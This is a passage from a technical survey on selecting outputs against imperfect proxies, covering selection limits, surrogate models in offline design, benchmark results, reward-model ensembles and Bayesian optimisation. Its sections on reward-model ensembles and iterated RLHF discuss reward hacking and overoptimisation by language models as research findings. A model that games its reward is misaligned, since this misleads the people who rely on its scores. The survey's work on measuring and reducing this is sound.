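| KL penalty or soft best-of-n | The base failure rate and the range of scores | Failures rise by at most a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$ |
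| HedgeTune | True values for a sample of answers | The sample, if the curve turns only once |
| Chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues | The correlation over base outputs | A minimum true value, useful for gentle selection |
| InferenceTimePessimism | The proxy's mean squared error and the coverage | Nearly the smallest possible loss in the worst case |

The first three guarantees hold however bad the proxy is. The two based on chi-squared can ensure a good result as well as a tolerable one, but they depend on measurements of the proxy's accuracy.

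Quantilisers get the highest average proxy score for a given limit on the largest factor by which any answer's probability is multiplied. Tilting does the same for a limit on the KL divergence, and the chi-squared penalty for a limit on the chi-squared divergence. In the next table, every method is set to multiply no answer's probability by more than about 20, with quantiles as the proxy score. The true values come from the example with independent normal errors.

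| Method | Setting | True value | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | q = 0.05 | 1.46 | 3.0 | 19 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.005 | 1.39 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| Best-of-n | n = 20 | 1.32 | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| Tilted distribution | β = 0.05 | 1.31 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

The limit on selection affects the value of the answers much more than the choice of method does. In the same example, best-of-10,000 returns answers worth 2.72. An engineer who starts from a failure rate of one in 10,000 and can tolerate one in 500 can let selection raise that rate by at most a factor of 20. If the proxy's errors are harmless, this limit reduces the value of the answers by at least 1.26.

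## Using uncertainty about the objective, with fixed data and with new data

A limit on selection applies to every candidate, including those the proxy scores reliably. An agent that knows how uncertain each score is can treat candidates differently. With fixed data, it has reason to lower an uncertain candidate's score because it can't correct a mistake later, but if it can collect new data, that candidate may be the most worth testing.

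Suppose a laboratory has three protein designs, each with an estimated binding strength and a standard deviation. The bounds in the table lie one standard deviation below and above the mean.

| Design | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| C after a reading of 10 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
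| C after a reading of 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

A has the highest mean, B the highest lower bound and C the highest upper bound. Suppose the laboratory can run one assay, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. If it tests C, C's mean moves 16/(16+4) = 80% of the way from 5 to the reading. C then ranks first by all three measures if the reading is 10, and last by all three if it is 1, in which case the laboratory can choose A or B instead.

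Because of this fallback, C is the best design to test. If the laboratory tests C and then picks the design with the highest mean, it can expect a strength of 6.98. The expected strength is 6.35 if it tests A and 6.00 if it tests B, the same as with no test.

Without a test, A has the highest expected strength, provided that the means and standard deviations are right. No penalty for uncertainty can improve on that average, by the earlier result on posterior means. Pessimism can still be justified because a bad result may do more harm than a good one does good. C has a 31% chance of a strength below 3, compared with 7% for A and almost none for B. Pessimism can also be justified because a learned model's raw predictions are not posterior means. They have not been shrunk towards a prior, and subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty is a rough substitute for doing so.

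### What each bound guarantees

Let $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ be the mean and standard deviation for candidate $x$, and suppose that every true value $f(x)$ lies within $b$ standard deviations of its mean. Let $x^*$ be the best candidate. If the agent picks the candidate $x_L$ with the highest lower bound, then

$$f(x_L)\ge \mu(x_L)-b\,\sigma(x_L)\ge \mu(x^*)-b\,\sigma(x^*)\ge f(x^*)-2b\,\sigma(x^*)$$

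The regret is at most $2b\,\sigma(x^*)$, which depends only on how uncertain the agent is about the best candidate, $x^*$. The bound stays the same however many other candidates the agent understands badly, but it is weak if the agent understands the best one badly.

If the agent picks the candidate $x_U$ with the highest upper bound, the same steps give a regret of at most $2b\,\sigma(x_U)$. This bound can be large because the rule favours uncertain candidates. However, the agent then tests $x_U$, which reduces $\sigma(x_U)$ and makes the agent less likely to repeat a bad choice.

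*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of design from fixed data, draws the same contrast between methods that can query the objective and methods that can't. It also suggests combining the two. The agent first spends its budget of tests on promising and uncertain candidates, then uses all the data it has collected to make a more cautious final choice.

### Designs from past measurements

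In offline model-based optimisation, engineers have a fixed set of designs with measured values and want to find a better design without making new measurements during the search. They train a proxy called a surrogate, usually a neural network, to predict the measured values. They then adjust a design by gradient ascent to raise its predicted value.

An invented example shows how this search moves outside the range of the data. A design is a single number $x$ with true value $4x-x^2$, and the past designs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight-line surrogate is $3x+\tfrac16$, with an error of at most 0.17 in that range. Each step of gradient ascent adds 0.3 to $x$.

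| Steps from x = 1 | Design x | Prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.17 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 5.87 | 3.99 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 12.17 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 5.2 | 15.77 | −6.24 |

The first three steps move outside the region covered by the data and reach a much better design, so a rule against all extrapolation would have prevented this gain. Further steps erase the gain, and the predictions don't show where to stop.

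A real surrogate is more flexible than a straight line but can still be wrong outside the data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* that small changes to a network's weights can greatly change its predictions there. Many networks fit the measurements about equally well, and the data can't determine which of them extrapolates correctly.

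*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) changes how the surrogate learns. During training, the program runs a few steps of gradient ascent from the known designs and adds a penalty for high predictions at the points it reaches. The surrogate $\hat f$ minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\right]+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}[\hat f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\hat f(x)]\right)$$

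where $y$ is the measured value and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term keeps predictions accurate on the data. The second lowers them where the search is heading and raises them on known designs. A flexible network can then form a peak near the data, and gradient ascent stops there. Pessimism is built into the surrogate, so the method needs no separate estimate of uncertainty.

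Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, object that the first few steps of a search cover only a small part of the space outside the data, so a longer search, or one with large jumps, can reach regions where no penalty was applied. Their method makes the surrogate's average prediction less sensitive to small changes in its weights, regardless of which search follows. They report improvements of up to 9.6% when they add it to existing methods.

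### Ranking, and accuracy along the path

Engineers usually train a surrogate to minimise its average squared error. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, March 2026) argues that the surrogate should instead learn to rank near-optimal designs above the rest. The paper's method, Distribution-Aware Ranking, trains mostly on pairs of past designs, one high-scoring and one lower-scoring.

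Their theory bounds the probability that the surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. The bound includes the surrogate's error on the training pairs, terms for limited data and model complexity, and a term that grows with the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. Measuring more designs of the same kind doesn't reduce the last term. They also trained surrogates for a two-dimensional function on the worst 60% of designs. Every surrogate they tried made more ranking errors farther from the data.

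They also claim to prove that ranking has an advantage over ordinary regression, but their bound for regression can't hold in general because it has no term for the distance between the data and the near-optimal designs. A surrogate can fit every past measurement exactly and still be wrong about excellent designs unlike any that were measured. Even if both bounds held, a lower upper bound would not prove that a method makes fewer errors, so the case for ranking rests on the experiments.

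In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (September 2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues ask where a surrogate has to be accurate, starting from earlier impossibility results. A program can learn some convex functions with values between 0 and 1 accurately on average from a reasonable number of samples, and can minimise them easily when it can query them. Yet no program that has only the samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. The samples reveal the value of almost every point but not the few features that determine where the minimum is.

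Their alternative requires accuracy only at the points the optimiser visits. Suppose the true objective has a single broad peak (it is concave), its slope never exceeds $G$, and the allowed region has width $D$. If the surrogate's gradient is wrong by at most $\zeta$ at each of the $T$ points on the path, the average of those points falls short of the best design by at most

$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt T}+\zeta D$$

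With $G=D=1$, $\zeta=0.05$ and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.06. More steps shrink only the first term, so the loss from wrong gradients remains. In the straight-line example, the gradient is wrong by at most 1 within the range of the data but by 7 at $x=4$, so the guarantee becomes useless as the search moves beyond the data.

The path depends on the surrogate, so engineers can't check this condition without measuring designs along the path. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem motivates their practical method but doesn't guarantee its results. The method links past designs into short paths of improvement, guided by the average gradient of ten surrogates, and trains a generator to continue such paths. Where the surrogates disagree, the method follows their average gradient less strictly.

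### What the benchmark measures

Most of this research uses Design-Bench, a set of design tasks with hidden objectives that researchers can evaluate at the end. Two tasks are to design the shape of a simulated walking robot, one is to design a superconducting material, and two are to design DNA sequences, of 8 and 10 letters, that bind to a protein. A score of 0 matches the worst design in the full dataset and 1 matches the best, but the method sees only part of that dataset. The results are averages over repeated runs. Those for Distribution-Aware Ranking come from Lyu, Tan and colleagues, and the others come from Qian and colleagues.

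| Method | Ant robot | D'Kitty robot | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Gradient ascent on the lowest of several surrogates | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 |
| Conservative objective models | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
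| Distribution-Aware Ranking | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 | 0.686 |
| Path learning of Qian and colleagues | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 |

On the Ant robot task, plain gradient ascent returned designs much worse than the best one it started with, and conservative training prevented this. On the superconductor task, conservative training gave a lower average than plain gradient ascent, and on the DNA tasks it made little difference. The value of pessimism thus depends on how well the surrogate extrapolates, which engineers don't know before they test the designs.

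The benchmark evaluates 128 proposed designs with the true objective and reports the best score. A method could propose 127 useless designs and still score well, so a laboratory that can make only one design can't tell from these scores how well it will do. The scores also vary between runs. An evolutionary search with no special precautions has the highest average on the Ant robot, 1.71, with a standard deviation of 0.75. On the 10-letter DNA task, the standard deviations are around 0.05, larger than most of the differences between methods.

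When a laboratory can test a whole batch, variety also matters, because near-identical designs are likely to fail together. In *Diversity By Design*, Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) show a standard method clustering its proposals around one of three equally good peaks. They add a term that keeps the proposals as varied as the good designs in the data, and report that quality remains comparable to the best methods. However, when Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods by their single best design, one version of Yao, Gee and Bastani's method had the worst average rank.

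### Ensembles of reward models

For language models, engineers usually estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, from different random starting points, and measuring how much their scores disagree. Suppose three models score one answer 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and another 4.0, 3.5 and 0.3. The second answer has the higher average, 2.6 against 2.0, but the first has the higher minimum, 1.9 against 0.3. A cautious agent ranks answers by the minimum, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

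*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested such rules in the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues and found that they reduced overoptimisation under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in the last stage of training. In the failures that remained, all the members made similar mistakes.

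Disagreement among ensemble members reflects only the errors they don't share, and they share some errors because they are trained on the same comparisons. If longer answers won most of those comparisons, every member can learn to reward length, and all of them will then overrate a padded answer by about the same amount. Members built on the same language model also tend to extrapolate in similar ways to cases the comparisons don't cover.

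In the example of 100 answers, suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, half of it common to all members and half independent. Averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.6 and raises the chosen answer's true value from 1.77 to 1.98. Averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to 2.05. If all the error were independent, averaging five members would raise it to 2.29.

### From curiosity to caution

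Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty with one reward model instead of several. They reverse a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which an agent gets a bonus for reaching situations that a small network can't predict. Their method, caution, subtracts a penalty for the same kind of prediction error:

1. Freeze the reward model and record the internal activations that its first layers compute for an answer.
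2. Train a smaller network to reproduce those activations on the language model's ordinary answers. This requires prompts but no human labels.
3. When choosing among new answers, measure the squared difference between the smaller network's output and the real activations.
4. Subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of that difference from the reward model's score, and keep the answer with the highest result.

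The smaller network should be accurate on answers like those it trained on and inaccurate on unusual ones. An answer that scores highly because it is unusual therefore gets a large penalty. This penalty applies to each answer separately, whereas the chi-squared methods limit how far the whole distribution of answers can move.

The experiments used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 answers per question. The smaller network was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains mostly other kinds of reasoning problems. Each cell gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

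| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy with the penalty rises steadily with the number of answers, but their table shows it falling 1.5 points from the peak.

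On the two harder sets, the penalty did better without the reward model. The penalty contains no direct information about which answers are correct, so the reward model must have been misleading, and choosing familiar answers was safer than following it. An engineer would need true answers to discover this. The best penalty strength also depends on how reliable the reward model is, although on GSM8K any $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.8 worked well.

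Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model scored a wordy, wrong answer near the top even though the answer wasn't in the required format, and the penalty moved it close to the bottom. The training answers usually followed that format, so the penalty can favour correctly formatted answers whether or not their reasoning is correct. It would also lower the score of an unusual but brilliant solution and fail to penalise a common mistake.

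The best accuracy at 512 answers was 81.0% when the smaller network had to reproduce the reward model's activations, but 74.9% when it had to reproduce the output of a random network. Larger predictors matched the activations more closely but worked slightly worse, probably because they could reproduce the activations for unusual answers too. Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model with a linear true reward, under strong assumptions about the networks.

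### Bayesian optimisation

When an agent can query the true objective, it can use uncertainty to decide what to test. Bayesian optimisation is the standard method when each test is expensive. As Yao and colleagues describe it, the procedure alternates between fitting a probabilistic surrogate and using it to pick new designs:

1. Fit a model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for every design.
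2. Score each design with an acquisition function, which measures how useful a test of it would be.
3. Test the design with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and start again.

The usual model is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown values of all designs as jointly normal, with a covariance $k(x,x')$ that is high when two designs are similar. With a prior mean of zero and readings $\mathbf y$ whose errors have variance $s^2$, the updated mean and variance of design $x$ are

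$$\mu(x)=\mathbf k^\top(\mathbf K+s^2\mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k^\top(\mathbf K+s^2\mathbf I)^{-1}\mathbf k$$

where $\mathbf K$ holds the covariances among the tested designs and $\mathbf k$ those between $x$ and the tested designs.

Suppose every design has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a test with error variance 0.25 gives one design a reading of 2. Its mean becomes 1.60 and its standard deviation 0.45. A similar, untested design, with a correlation of 0.8 with the first, moves to a mean of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.70. A very different untested design, with a correlation of 0.1, moves to a mean of only 0.16, and its standard deviation stays at about 1.00.

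The upper-confidence rule uses $\mu(x)+b\,\sigma(x)$ as its acquisition function. With $b=2$, the scores are 2.49 for the tested design, 2.68 for the similar one and 2.15 for the different one. The agent tests the similar design next, because it is promising and still uncertain. Another common acquisition function, expected improvement, scores a design by the average amount it would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

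Kim and colleagues note that the exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of readings. For large datasets, engineers often instead use neural network ensembles, whose uncertainty estimates can be less reliable.

### The regret guarantee

If the true values stay within the bounds, each test under the upper-confidence rule has regret at most $2b\,\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the tested design's standard deviation just before test $t$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total regret over $T$ tests is at most $2b\sqrt{T\sum_t\sigma_t^2}$.

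The sum of variances can't grow quickly, because every test of an uncertain design provides information. The total information in $T$ readings is $\tfrac12\sum_t\log(1+\sigma_t^2/s^2)$. Let $\gamma_T$ be the most that any $T$ tests could provide. If no prior variance exceeds 1, then $\sigma_t^2\le\log(1+\sigma_t^2/s^2)/\log(1+1/s^2)$, and therefore

$$\text{total regret}\;\le\; b\sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,\gamma_T}{\log(1+1/s^2)}}$$

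To keep the bounds valid for all designs and all tests with high probability, $b$ has to grow slowly with $T$. The average regret per test goes to zero if $b^2\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$. This condition holds for smooth objectives with few variables, because each reading gives a lot of information about neighbouring designs. A rough objective or one with many variables may require an impractical number of tests.

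Optimism works here because each test corrects the surrogate where its errors would affect the choice of design. The design with the highest upper bound is often overrated, and testing it lowers its score and the scores of similar designs. If the errors of different candidates are unrelated, each test corrects only one candidate, so in the docking example 100 tests would remove at most 100 of the 10,000 overrated molecules.

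### Comparisons and retraining

When people compare answers instead of scoring them, an agent can model the answers' hidden utilities with a Gaussian process and use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the probability of each preference. After updating on the comparisons, the distribution over utilities is no longer Gaussian, so the agent uses an approximation. It then chooses the next pair for people to compare, for instance the answer it currently rates highest and the one most likely to beat it by a wide margin.

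A comparison gives less information than a good measurement. Suppose two independent answers have utilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a person compares them without error. The winner's mean rises to 0.56, the loser's falls to −0.56, and both standard deviations fall only to 0.83. Measuring one answer directly, with the error variance of 0.25 used above, would reduce its standard deviation to 0.45. Comparisons also leave the overall level of utility unknown, so the agent may find the best answer without learning whether it is good enough.

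Retraining a reward model during optimisation applies the same idea less formally. Human judges compare answers the agent has chosen, and their comparisons show where the current reward model rates answers too highly. In the earlier example with three outputs, the overrated bad answer makes up 2% of ordinary outputs but wins best-of-100 87% of the time. Judges who see the winners will therefore find the fault almost at once, much sooner than if they saw ordinary answers.

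Gao and colleagues derived theoretically that repeated retraining should help, but did not test this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining with simulated preferences in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but each round helped less than the one before. Restarting every round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. Runs that continued from the latest model often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so new labels may come too late if the first round goes badly.

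When no new labels are available, engineers can retrain the reward model on the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more weight to past comparisons whose answers resemble the language model's current ones. This adapts the reward model to the answers it now has to score, but it can't show what people think of answers unlike any in the comparisons.

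### Wrong surrogates and harmful queries

The regret guarantee fails if the true values lie outside the bounds. Suppose the laboratory's surrogate gives design C a standard deviation of 1 instead of 4, while C's true strength is 9 and A's is 6.5. C's upper bound is then 6, and the laboratory tests A first. As tests accumulate, A's upper bound settles near 6.5, so a laboratory that always adds one standard deviation will keep testing A and never test C. If the bounds widened over time, it would eventually test C, but possibly after many wasted tests.

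A Gaussian process can be overconfident in this way when it assumes too much smoothness. Kim and colleagues mention that changing a single amino acid can alter a protein's properties abruptly. A surrogate that treats the original and altered proteins as nearly identical will make a confident but wrong prediction about the altered one. Engineers can check the bounds by predicting each new reading before they take it, but readings near past designs are weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere. When the readings are human judgements, collecting more of them won't remove a bias that all the judges share.

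Some queries do harm. For example, Yao and colleagues note that nobody can give patients arbitrary doses of a dangerous molecule to find out how well it works. The upper-confidence rule doesn't prevent such queries, because its guarantee covers only total regret, which allows a few terrible tests as long as later choices are good.

Under a safer rule, the laboratory tests only candidates whose lower bound exceeds a safety threshold. If a strength below 3 is dangerous and the laboratory requires a margin of two standard deviations, the lower bounds are 2 for A, 4.5 for B and −3 for C. Only B qualifies, and testing B has almost no value. The laboratory can make progress only if B's result reduces the uncertainty about A enough to raise A's lower bound above 3. Otherwise, it may never reach a very good design because no safe test leads to it. The rule also depends on correct bounds, and an overconfident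 surrogate would make dangerous tests appear safe.

An agent can sometimes replace a dangerous test with a safer one, such as running a simulation, trying a smaller dose or asking a person about a plan before carrying it out. Each of these is another proxy. For example, a person who approves a plan from its description may overlook the same danger the agent did.
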